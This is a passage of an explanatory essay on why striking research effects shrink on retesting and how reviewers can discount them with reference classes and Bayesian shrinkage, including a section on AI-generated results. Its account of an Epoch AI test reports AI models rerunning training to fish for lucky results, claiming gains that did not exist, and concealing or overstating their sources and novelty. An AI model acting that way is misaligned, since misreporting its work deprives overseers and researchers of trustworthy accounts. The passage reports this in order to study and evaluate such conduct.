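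For the same reason, a failed repeat of the same size should change a reviewer's mind less than a successful one, and a single small failure does not refute a striking result. By their estimate, a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of being practically nil (meaning that a same-sized study would have under a 5% chance of detecting it). A successful replication cuts this to 2%, while a failure raises it only to 21%. In the third literature, the starting figure is 76%, and a success cuts it to 21%.

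### What causes the decline

Even if every study were flawless, chance and selection would make reported effects shrink on retesting, through the winner's curse. In the fields that Vu and Faridani studied, this appears to be enough to explain the replication rates. Their model includes no misconduct, faulty measurement or differences between the original study and the repeat, yet it predicts those rates well. These other causes may also be present, but a low replication rate is not evidence of them.

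In the 2026 project, Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive claims, which by itself guarantees some decline in effect size. But when they extracted every result from a subsample of 200 papers, about 90% were significant, so restricting the project to positive claims excluded only about a tenth of results. Most of the filtering had probably happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to publish.

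Small samples make the effects of selection worse, but without selection they scatter estimates in both directions. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* shows this by comparing 82 mega-trials, each with more than 10,000 participants, with smaller trials of the same treatments. The smaller trials gave similar results overall, but those published before the mega-trial were more favourable, which suggests that being early matters as well as being small. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* found a similar pattern in the pandemic. Odds ratios in small trials were on average 0.85 times those in large ones (lower means a greater benefit). For small trials published before the first large one, the figure was 0.81.

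Bias, meaning faults of design or conduct that push results in one direction, is harder to isolate. The small COVID-19 trials also had more problems with missing data and measuring outcomes, so comparing small with large trials mixes bias with chance. Only 9 of the 44 early trials in the Oxford study had a low risk of bias. Researchers can look for bias more directly by comparing trials whose plans were publicly registered with unregistered trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* reports that unregistered trials gave odds ratios 0.85 times those of registered ones, but the confidence interval, 0.67 to 1.08, is consistent with no difference.

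Replication cannot detect a bias that the original study and the repeat share. Tyner and colleagues warn that the two studies may agree because both use the same faulty measure. The declines in these records therefore provide little evidence about artefacts that survive repetition, which are among the most worrying explanations for an unusually large effect.

An effect may also differ between the people, animals or cells of the two studies. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) recommends treating an original and its replication as different collections of participants and situations, with no reason to expect the same effect size from both. This surely accounts for some of the variation. But differences in setting ought to raise effects about as often as they lower them, unless researchers started, by chance or by choice, where the effect was strongest.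 Yet in the cancer project only 3 of 97 effects were at least as large on replication, and in the Oxford study all but 1 of 44 moved toward zero. Errington and colleagues also found that replications were not consistently more successful when the original authors had shared their materials.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past claims that a reviewer compares a new claim with, and the choice of class can matter more than any later calculation. The invented trial of 40 patients, in which the drug had an odds ratio of 6.0 and a p-value of 0.013, belongs to several classes.

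| Reference class | Record on retesting | What it suggests for the invented drug |
|---|---|---|
| Small trials in general (COVID-19 treatments) | Odds ratios 0.85 times those of large trials | An odds ratio of about 5.1 |
| First trials with a very large effect | 90% became smaller; median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20 | An odds ratio of about 2.8 |
| Very large effects with p from 0.001 to 0.05 | A large trial confirmed 6 of 23 | About one chance in four that a large trial would confirm it |
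| Very large effects with p below 0.001 | A large trial confirmed 19 of 21 | Does not apply |

The figure of 2.8 is a rough estimate, made by reducing the logarithm of 6.0 in the same proportion as the logarithm of the median. The third row is rougher still, because the drug's relative risk is 3.0 and the Oxford surgeons required 5. Even so, a funder would conclude from the first row that the published figure was nearly right, and from the third that the drug would probably disappoint.

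The first row is the wrong one to use because the reviewer is looking at the trial for its striking effect, and most small trials in the COVID-19 comparison did not have one. The claims in a reference class should share the features that drew attention to this claim and any others known to affect how well claims hold up: study size, strength of evidence, and whether the study was the first of its kind. All of these features must be visible before anyone retests the claim. "Breakthroughs that changed medicine" is not a legitimate class, because it includes only claims that succeeded.

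Replication rates also differed by kind of experiment. In the cancer project, 43% of positive effects replicated with statistical significance, but the rate was 12% (3 of 25) for animal experiments and 54% (39 of 72) for experiments on cells and other non-animal systems. The non-animal experiments replicated more often and had also reported larger effects, with a median standardised difference of 3.65, against 1.61 for the animal experiments. On retesting, the non-animal median still fell to 0.79.

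Each added condition leaves fewer cases. The Oxford team began with 85,002 comparisons and ended with 44, and those 44 are unusual because somebody thought the question worth a large trial. They exclude treatments so obviously effective that nobody ran another trial, as well as treatments that everyone dropped. With so few cases, a reviewer does better to report the range of estimates from two or three defensible classes than to defend a precise estimate from one. A later method in this reference avoids sharp cut-offs by using the signal-to-noise ratios of all Cochrane trials.

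Enthusiasts will want to place a very large effect in the class with p-values below 0.001, and sometimes they will be right. An effect with evidence that strong deserves a proper retest soon. But the record of 19 out of 21 in that class comes from early randomised trials of a treatment chosen beforehand. It does not apply if a laboratory got its p-value of 0.001 by trying a thousand candidates and reporting the best.

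## Whether the historical record applies to AI-generated results

Nearly all the retests described so far were of research done by people. A reviewer of an AI-generated result has to decide whether to apply the same discount, and there are reasonable arguments for both a larger and a smaller one.

One reason to discount AI-generated results more heavily is that AI searches are broad, which makes the winner's curse worse. The companies that build these systems also gain when the systems look like great scientists. And an AI system often writes up its own work, sometimes more confidently than the data justify. On the other hand, AI may search where people could not, as astronomers did with the first telescopes, and there may be large effects left to find there. AI is also improving so quickly that a success rate from two years ago may describe a much less capable system.

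But human research also involved wide searches for effects, people with a stake in the results, and papers that overstated their findings. The amount by which effects shrank on retesting already reflects these problems, so a different discount for AI-generated results makes sense only if AI has made the problems worse or better.

### The materials claims of 2023

In late 2023 *Nature* published two papers that seemed to transform materials science. Google DeepMind's GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals are stable, had produced 2.2 million new structures. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had attempted 58 new compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them.

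Merchant and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, counted 2.2 million structures that their calculations found stable compared with materials already known. That number fell to about 381,000 when the team also compared the structures with one another, because many were less stable than others on the list. The remainder was still several times the 48,000 stable crystals known before. But "stable" refers to a calculated energy, which Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, call only a proxy for stability. Trying to make a compound can take months, and researchers then have to interpret what they produced.

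The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked through part of the list and found no strikingly novel compounds, though they expected a list that long to contain some. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) describes a significant portion of the structures as unstable or as trivial variations on known compounds. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who write about AI hype, report in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that a sample of 250 compounds was "mostly junk".

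Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the paper and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. The paper reported 736 such matches. These show that the method can find real compounds, but they are about 0.2% of the 381,000 predicted materials.

The criticism of the A-Lab was more damaging. The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which shows how atoms are arranged by the way they scatter X-rays, and used software to interpret the patterns. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new. They found the automatic analysis unreliable. They argued that in about two-thirds of the cases the laboratory had probably made a known compound, in which different elements share the same positions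 at random, and misidentified it as the ordered new compound it was meant to make. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a person could analyze the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

That is a fair defence of the laboratory's engineering, but it doesn't support the claimed number of new materials. A reviewer who had halved the claim, in line with the typical decline in psychology, would have expected about 20 new compounds, but the critics found none. All 41 identifications depended on the same software, so a single weakness in it could undermine them all, and discounts based on past declines don't allow for that.

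Commercial interest doesn't explain it either, since the A-Lab belonged to a US national laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor blame researchers' high expectations of AI, which tend to make them suspect a mistake when their model does badly and believe the result when it does well, even though they should look hardest for a flaw when a score is surprisingly good. They list about 650 papers in 30 fields affected by data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model. The list doesn't give a failure rate, because it includes only papers in which somebody found the error.

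### Epoch AI's test

The best evidence on how AI systems describe their own work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

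On a generous reading, the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when compared at similar running times, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it did.

For a reviewer, the write-ups matter more than the scores. When the models got stuck, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Choosing the best rerun creates a winner's curse within a single paper,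 because the best of five runs of a worthless method will score, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above the method's true performance.

Two newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this. Fable 5.1 presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. All four models overstated how new their contributions were or how much they mattered.

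SDPO is a harsh standard for judging ability because it is a human success that made it into a paper. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably also have fallen short of it. The test also involved only one task. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar outcome in two other case studies, in which agents did all the engineering for research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

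People overstate results too, as the weak baselines in McGreivy and Hakim's review showed. Epoch AI didn't ask human researchers to write up the same task, so its test can't show that AI is worse. But the test does justify discounting a report more heavily when an AI system wrote it and nobody has checked the logs, because Epoch AI's staff needed the transcripts to find out why the reruns had happened.

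### Rising ability and unexplored ground

Strong evidence supports the argument from rapid progress. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Fable 5 later scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer AI model and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours.

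Both tasks have a clear score, so the improved results show that AI systems are getting better at reaching a defined goal, but not that their reports are becoming more accurate. Astra, for example, outscored its predecessor but concealed its source. Rising ability is a good reason to raise the prior that an AI system has found something real, but a poor reason to accept the effect size it reports.

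The evidence that AI explores new areas is weaker. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. They also prompted 12 leading models from four companies for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models produced similar ideas. If AI mostly works where data are already plentiful, its results resemble the human results in the historical record, and the old discounts are a sensible starting point. But averages can't rule out exceptions, and most of the 41.3 million papers predate today's AI agents.

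### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced what looked like such an exception. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reports that AI agents found an unusual arrangement in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The row resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

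The search was very wide. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents worked for 21.5 hours on a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, why people might have missed the repeats. Ordinary software sorts DNA by features that somebody chose beforehand. Experts can notice other oddities, but they can't keep up with databases that double every four years. One agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw sequence.

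Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published, but it had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication and had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. Months earlier, Mossel had pointed out that outsiders can't search a model's training data, so they can't tell whether a finding was already in it.

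The parties also disagree about how much the AI did. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report describes a second phase in which the human authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

None of this is a dispute about the size of an effect. The most striking figure comes from data already published, in which RNA copied from the repeats made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. This suggests that the repeats do something, but the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system is for. One biologist's widely shared post, quoted in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working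 out what it does.

So this finding has no effect size that could shrink. If Mestre's team found the repeats independently, we can be more certain that the repeats exist, but it becomes less clear that Claude found them first. A referee can accept that the repeats are real, leave open who found them first, and still decline to compare the finding with CRISPR until someone shows what the enzyme does.

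### AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

Drug development provides a rarer kind of evidence, a count of AI successes and failures that reviewers can compare with a long human record. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, followed AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. For comparison, the trade association BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) covers more than 12,000 transitions from one phase to the next across the industry.

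| Trial phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Industry rate, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (mainly safety) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 69% to 96% | 52% |
| Phase II (first real test of benefit) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17% to 69% | 29% |

The Phase I result is impressive. If each drug had the industry's 52% chance of success, at least 21 successes in 24 would occur in about one in 3,500 groups of 24 drugs. AI may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, or the companies may have chosen well-understood biological targets, for which safety problems are less common. The count is compatible with either explanation.

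Phase II matters more for claims of large benefit, and the evidence there is thin. If ten drugs each had a 29% chance of success, four or more would succeed about a third of the time. The figures are therefore compatible with both no improvement and a doubling of the success rate. In Phase III, where large trials test whether the benefit holds up, the industry success rate was 58%. There is no comparable record for AI-discovered drugs yet, and rentosertib, one of the most advanced, entered that phase only in September 2026.

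### When checking is cheap

Most of this uncertainty does not apply to mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, existed the next day.

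These claims were at least as surprising as a 79-fold gain in cloning, and they came from companies with the same interest in impressing people. Mathematicians still dispute who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result, as biologists do for the enzyme. But people can know the theorem is true without settling that dispute or trusting OpenAI.

The arithmetic of Bayes' theorem shows why. A significant result from a single unbiased study has a likelihood ratio of about 16. Suppose that a proof check accepts every correct proof and only one false claim in 100,000, a ratio of 100,000. (The figure is invented, and it includes the risk that the formal statement differs from the problem people meant, which a person still has to check.)

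| Prior probability | After a significant study | After the proof check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 99% |

An optimist and a sceptic who read the same study still disagree widely, but after the proof check they agree almost completely. When checking is this easy and decisive, the prior hardly matters, and neither does which historical record is used.

How quickly results can be verified also affects which AI successes people hear about. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Bisht and colleagues similarly contrast proof assistants, which respond within seconds, with physical experiments, which give slow and often ambiguous results. A run of successes in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that an unchecked claim about a battery material is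 correct.

Some empirical claims are nearly as easy to check as a proof. If an AI system reports that it has made a program five times faster, a reviewer can run both versions on the same machine and compare the outputs, which is a better use of time than debating how likely such a speedup is.

### Mixing an old record with a thin new one

For most laboratory and medical claims no such check exists, and the reviewer has a long record of human research and a handful of AI cases. Using only the human record assumes that AI has changed nothing, but there may be as few as ten AI cases to rely on instead. The reviewer can combine the two using the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion.

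A beta prior has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act like *a* successes and *b* failures already seen. After *s* successes in *n* new cases, the estimated success rate is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The old record supplies the ratio of *a* to *b*, but the reviewer has to choose their sum, which is the number of AI cases the old record counts as. That sum should be far smaller than the number of cases in the old record. If a reviewer entered thousands of past trials at full weight, no set of results from ten AI drugs could noticeably change the estimate.

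For the Phase II drugs, the industry success rate is 29%. If the reviewer gives that rate the same weight as 20 AI cases, *a* is 5.8 and *b* is 14.2. Adding 4 successes in 10 gives (5.8 + 4)/(20 + 10) = 0.33. The next AI-discovered drug of this kind therefore has an estimated 33% chance of success, with a 95% range for the underlying rate of about 17% to 50%. Both the estimate and the range depend on the weight the reviewer chooses.

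| What the old record is worth | Phase II estimate | Phase I estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 AI cases | 36% | 81% |
| 20 AI cases | 33% | 71% |
| 100 AI cases | 30% | 59% |

The choice between the two records matters a great deal in Phase I but barely in Phase II, where they roughly agree. The new Phase I cases would be very improbable at the historical rate, which is a reason to give the historical record little weight, at least for drugs like the 24 in the count.

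Arguments for a heavier or lighter discount should change the weight given to the old record rather than the 29% itself, because no evidence yet shows how far to raise that figure for a powerful new instrument or lower it for corporate hype. Someone who thinks AI research differs greatly from human research, for better or worse, should count the old record as worth only a few cases, so that the AI results soon outweigh it. If AI has changed only one step, such as choosing the molecule, and the later trials work as they always have, the old record deserves a high weight.

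The formula's accuracy depends on the list of AI cases. A reviewer should decide what counts as a case, and what counts as success, before looking up how any case turned out. Press releases are a poor source of cases because companies announce their successes more readily than their failures. If four of ten cases succeeded, leaving out three unannounced failures would raise the apparent success rate from 40% to 57%.

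## Computing an estimate with a prior

A reference class shows roughly how far similar effects fell on retesting. Reviewers usually also want an adjusted figure for a particular estimate, which they can compute by shrinkage, using the estimate's standard error. The calculation assumes that the measurement is sound, so the estimate differs from the truth only by random error, and that the researchers planned the comparison in advance. For odds ratios and other ratios, the reviewer does all the arithmetic on natural logarithms, then converts the answer back.

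### The normal case

Call the true effect β, the estimate b and its standard error s. Suppose the reviewer believes that effects of this kind cluster around zero and follow a normal curve with standard deviation τ, the prior spread. For a given true effect, the estimate also follows a normal curve, centred on β with standard deviation s. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two curves:

exp(−β²/2τ²) × exp(−(b − β)²/2s²)

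The product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the slope to zero gives β/τ² = (b − β)/s², and solving for β gives

posterior mean = b × τ²/(τ² + s²)

The reviewer keeps a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of the estimate, where τ is the prior spread and s is the standard error. If the two are equal, the share is one half. If the study is very precise, s is small and the reviewer keeps nearly all of the estimate. For an odds ratio, the share applies on the logarithmic scale, so keeping half of an odds ratio of 9 gives 3, not 4.5. The posterior standard deviation is sτ/√(s² + τ²), which is always smaller than s.

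Van Zwet and Cator show that whether shrinking b introduces a bias, as some researchers object, depends on what one holds fixed. If the true effect is fixed and the experiment is repeated many times, b is right on average and the shrunken estimate is too small. If the estimate is fixed and one averages over all the true effects that could have produced it, the shrunken estimate is right and b is too large. A reviewer is in the second position, since they have one estimate and don't know the true effect. Van Zwet and Cator also proved that, if the prior is correct, the shrunken estimate's bias in magnitude disappears as one selects larger and larger results, whereas the winner's curse makes the bias of b grow.

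### How wide to make the prior

The formula gives a good estimate only if τ is well chosen, and a reviewer can dismiss any effect by picking a small enough τ. The prior's centre matters too. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, distinguishes a sceptical prior centred on harm from one centred on zero, and recommends the latter as the default for clinical trials. A prior centred on zero can treat most effects as small without assuming that new treatments tend to hurt people.

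Experience in a field can suggest the spread. In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) advised cancer researchers that treatments preventing or substantially delaying a third of all deaths "are very rarely devised". Treatments that halve the rate of other bad events, such as relapse, sometimes appear. Cutting the death rate by a third is a change of 0.41 on the log scale. If 95% of treatments have effects within 0.41 of zero, τ is 0.41/1.96 = 0.21. If the 95% limit is instead a halving, or 0.69 on the log scale, τ is 0.35.

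That difference matters because in a trial with a standard error of 0.25, a spread of 0.21 keeps 41% of the estimate and a spread of 0.35 keeps 66%. Peto and colleagues' judgement is also fifty years old and came mostly from cancer trials. Two sensible experts could easily choose spreads further apart than these, so it would be better to estimate the spread from data.

### The spread of effects in 23,551 trials

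*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) estimates the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios across 23,551 randomised trials in the Cochrane database. These ratios can't be observed directly, but the z-value of each trial's main efficacy outcome is its signal-to-noise ratio plus random noise with a known standard deviation of 1. We don't know the noise in any single trial, but we do know how much noise adds to the spread of all the z-values, so we can remove its contribution using a method called deconvolution.

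The team described the z-values as a mixture of four normal curves, all centred on zero. Variances of independent quantities add, so subtracting the noise variance of 1 from each curve's variance leaves the variance of the signal-to-noise ratio. The widest curve has a standard deviation of 5.73 and so a variance of 32.8. Subtracting 1 leaves 31.8, which gives a standard deviation of 5.64 for the signal-to-noise ratio.

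| Share of the mixture | Spread of z-values | Spread of signal-to-noise ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 |

The four curves are a convenient way to draw one curve with a tall centre and long tails, and don't represent four kinds of trial. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) tried between one and six curves in an earlier analysis of almost the same data, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, and found that using more than four made no visible difference.

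The trials' median power to detect the true effect is 13%, and only 12% of them reach the 80% that planners usually aim for. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn point out that low power does not mean the planners miscalculated, because they planned for an effect that would matter to patients, and many treatments have a smaller effect.

To find out what a given p-value implies, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues drew a million signal-to-noise ratios from this distribution, added noise to each and compared the simulated estimates with the true values.

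| p-value | Median exaggeration ratio | A quarter of trials exaggerate by at least | 95% interval contains the true effect | Same-sized repeat is significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 | 3.51 | 94% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 | 2.81 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 | 2.25 | 87% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 87% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 89% | 86% |

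To use this table, a reviewer only has to divide the estimate by the median ratio, or divide its logarithm if the estimate is an odds ratio or a hazard ratio. The direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size. When the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, the direction is correct 95% of the time. The results just short of significance, in the top row, exaggerate the effect the most. The authors think "winner's curse" is something of a misnomer because the overestimation does not begin at p = 0.05.

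*Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* reports a test of the method that compared one trial's estimate with the others in the same meta-analysis. The shrunken estimates had smaller errors, less bias and more accurate intervals than the usual ones, both among significant results and among all results. In *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), van Zwet says the method cuts mean squared error by about half, roughly as much as doubling a trial's sample would. That figure is an average over the database that supplied the prior, so it doesn't show that the method works for other kinds of claims.

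### Why strong evidence survives

With a single normal prior, the share kept is the same for every result with the same standard error, however extreme the result is. A mixture behaves differently, because the result itself is evidence about which of the four curves the trial came from. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, give the exact calculation. If the spread of signal-to-noise ratios in one curve is t, that curve alone would keep a share t²/(t² + 1). After seeing z, the reviewer weights each curve in proportion to

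(share of the mixture)/√(t² + 1) × exp(−z²/(2(t² + 1)))

and averages the four shares with those weights.

| Spread of the curve | Share it would keep | Weight before the result | Weight at z = 2.5 | Weight at z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.27 | 32% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 1.42 | 0.67 | 31% | 36% | 4% |
| 2.16 | 0.82 | 30% | 41% | 41% |
| 5.64 | 0.97 | 7% | 6% | 55% |
| **Average share kept** | | | **0.69** | **0.90** |

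At a z-value of 2.5, the reviewer keeps 69% of the estimate. At 6, the narrow curves are very unlikely to have produced the result, so the widest curve largely determines the estimate and the reviewer keeps 90%. With a single normal curve of the same overall variance, 4.37, the reviewer would keep 4.37/5.37, or 81%, in both cases, which is too much for the weak result and too little for the strong one. The two methods give the same answer at a z-value of about 4.

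The dutasteride trial has a z-value of −5.0. Adjusting its log odds ratio with the Cochrane distribution leaves 85% of it, which moves the odds ratio only from 0.74 to 0.78. For the invented 40-patient trial, with a z-value of 2.48, the odds ratio drops from 6.0 to 3.4.

A heavy-tailed prior gives very large effects more probability than a normal curve does. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on what happens when such a prior disagrees with the data. If the prior and the error are both normal, the posterior mean always falls between the prior mean and the estimate. For example, if the prior is centered on zero, its standard deviation and the standard error are both 1, and the estimate is 6, the formula gives 3. That is three standard errors below the estimate and three prior standard deviations above zero, so it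 fits neither the data nor the prior. With a heavy-tailed prior, the posterior instead stays close to one of the two, and the other has less influence as the disagreement grows.

When the prior and the reported effect conflict sharply, the combined estimate stays closer to the one with the lighter tail. Here that is the reported effect, because the calculation treats its random error as strictly normal, which practically rules out an error of six standard errors. If an instrument or a program sometimes fails badly, that assumption is wrong, and the combined estimate may need to stay closer to the prior. A heavy-tailed prior therefore keeps true discoveries from being shrunk too much, but it doesn't protect against artefacts.

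A normal prior can shrink an exceptional case too much, and the standard example comes from baseball. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, discusses predictions of players' batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) in the 1970 season. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, reanalysed the data, which cover 18 players. Roberto Clemente had the best start, with an average of 0.400 in his first 45 attempts, against 0.265 for the group. Shrinkage with a normal prior predicted that he would average 0.290 for the rest of the season, but he averaged 0.346.

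Shrinkage still gave better predictions for the group as a whole. Using the raw early averages as predictions gave a mean squared error three and a half times as large. But the normal prior moved every player's estimate toward the average by the same proportion, including that of Clemente, the one player who really was far above it. Pericchi and Perez tried a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose middle half covered the same range as the normal prior's. It predicted 0.314 for Clemente and reduced the total squared error by 5%.

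The improvement is modest, comes from one small dataset, and does not hold for every player. Munson began at 0.178 and then batted 0.316. The Cauchy prior shrank his early average toward the group's less than the normal prior did, so its prediction was worse, at 0.238 instead of 0.245. Clemente's early average was only about two standard errors above the group's, so any sensible prior would shrink it. Heavy tails make a much bigger difference at five or six standard errors.

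In his *Rejoinder* (2010) to commentators, Efron imagines the same thing happening to "the Clemente of drugs", and says that pulling down the estimate might be less desirable there. He still calls relying entirely on direct evidence "an unaffordable luxury" in large-scale analyses, and doesn't conclude that people should stop shrinking estimates. Trial statisticians have a similar concern about patient subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) found that a heavy-tailed prior called the horseshoe, which shrinks small effects strongly but a few large ones very little, seemed better suited than a normal prior in some settings.

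### An odds ratio of 12

Suppose a small trial reports an odds ratio of 12 with a z-value of 2.58, so p is just under 0.01. The log odds ratio is 2.485 and the standard error is 2.485/2.58 = 0.963. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 79.

A sceptical reviewer chooses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log odds ratio, which puts 95% of true odds ratios between 0.38 and 2.7. The share of the reported log odds ratio kept is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.928) = 0.212, so the posterior mean is 0.212 × 2.485 = 0.53, an odds ratio of 1.7.

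With the Cochrane distribution, the share of the estimate kept at a z-value of 2.58 is 0.697, so the posterior mean is 0.697 × 2.485 = 1.73, an odds ratio of about 5.6. Dividing by the exaggeration ratio from the table gives nearly the same answer, 2.485/1.41 = 1.76, an odds ratio of 5.8.

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Chance that the drug at least doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prior, spread 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 to 4.0 | 35% |
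| Cochrane distribution | 5.6 | 1.0 to 37 | 86% |
| Median of first trials with very large effects, after retesting | 4.2 | – | – |

The last row is the figure that Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis found for first trials whose median odds ratio had been 11.88.

The two priors differ mainly in how common they make huge effects. Under the sceptical prior, a true odds ratio of at least 5 (or at most 0.2) has a probability of about 1 in 800. Under the Cochrane distribution, the prior probability is about 26%, because that distribution describes effects in units of the standard error, and in a trial this small one standard error is nearly one unit of log odds. In the retesting record, perhaps one or two comparisons in a hundred showed very large effects with solid support, so the sceptical prior seems to make such effects too rare and the Cochrane distribution too common.

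Van Zwet and Gelman give two reasons for scaling the prior by the standard error. First, switching units or swapping the two groups then cannot change the conclusion. Second, they argue that researchers plan studies just large enough to detect the effect they expect, so small studies tend to go with large effects. That is often true, but many trials are small because money or patients ran out, and for those the method keeps too much of the estimate.

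The estimate also depends on the quality of the collection of studies. Van Zwet and Gelman say that the main difficulty is finding studies free of publication bias, and the Cochrane analysis uses the database's z-values unadjusted. If trials with disappointing results are missing from the database, the true effects are smaller than the distribution implies, and 5.6 is again too high.

The sceptical prior has a different weakness. Its thin tails give a true odds ratio of 12 almost no probability, so it would shrink the estimate for a real breakthrough in a small trial as much as it would for a fluke. The retested median of 4.2 does not take this trial's p-value into account. It combines weak and strong results, and half of the trials ended above it.

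All three figures also leave out variation between settings. Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024) point out in *Meta-analysis with a single study* that a single study cannot be used to estimate how large this variation is. Treating the study's effect as the general effect makes the interval too narrow. For the odds ratio of 12, the interval of 1.0 to 37 is already so wide that allowing for this variation hardly changes the conclusion, but it could for a large, precise study.

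If the odds ratio of 12 comes from an ordinary randomised trial of a treatment chosen beforehand, it is reasonable to plan on an odds ratio of about 4 to 6. If the outcome is death, a figure nearer 1.7 is appropriate, because very large benefits for that outcome have almost never held up. Even the Cochrane calculation leaves about a one in five chance that the true odds ratio is above 12, so a reviewer should not present the shrunken figure as an upper limit.

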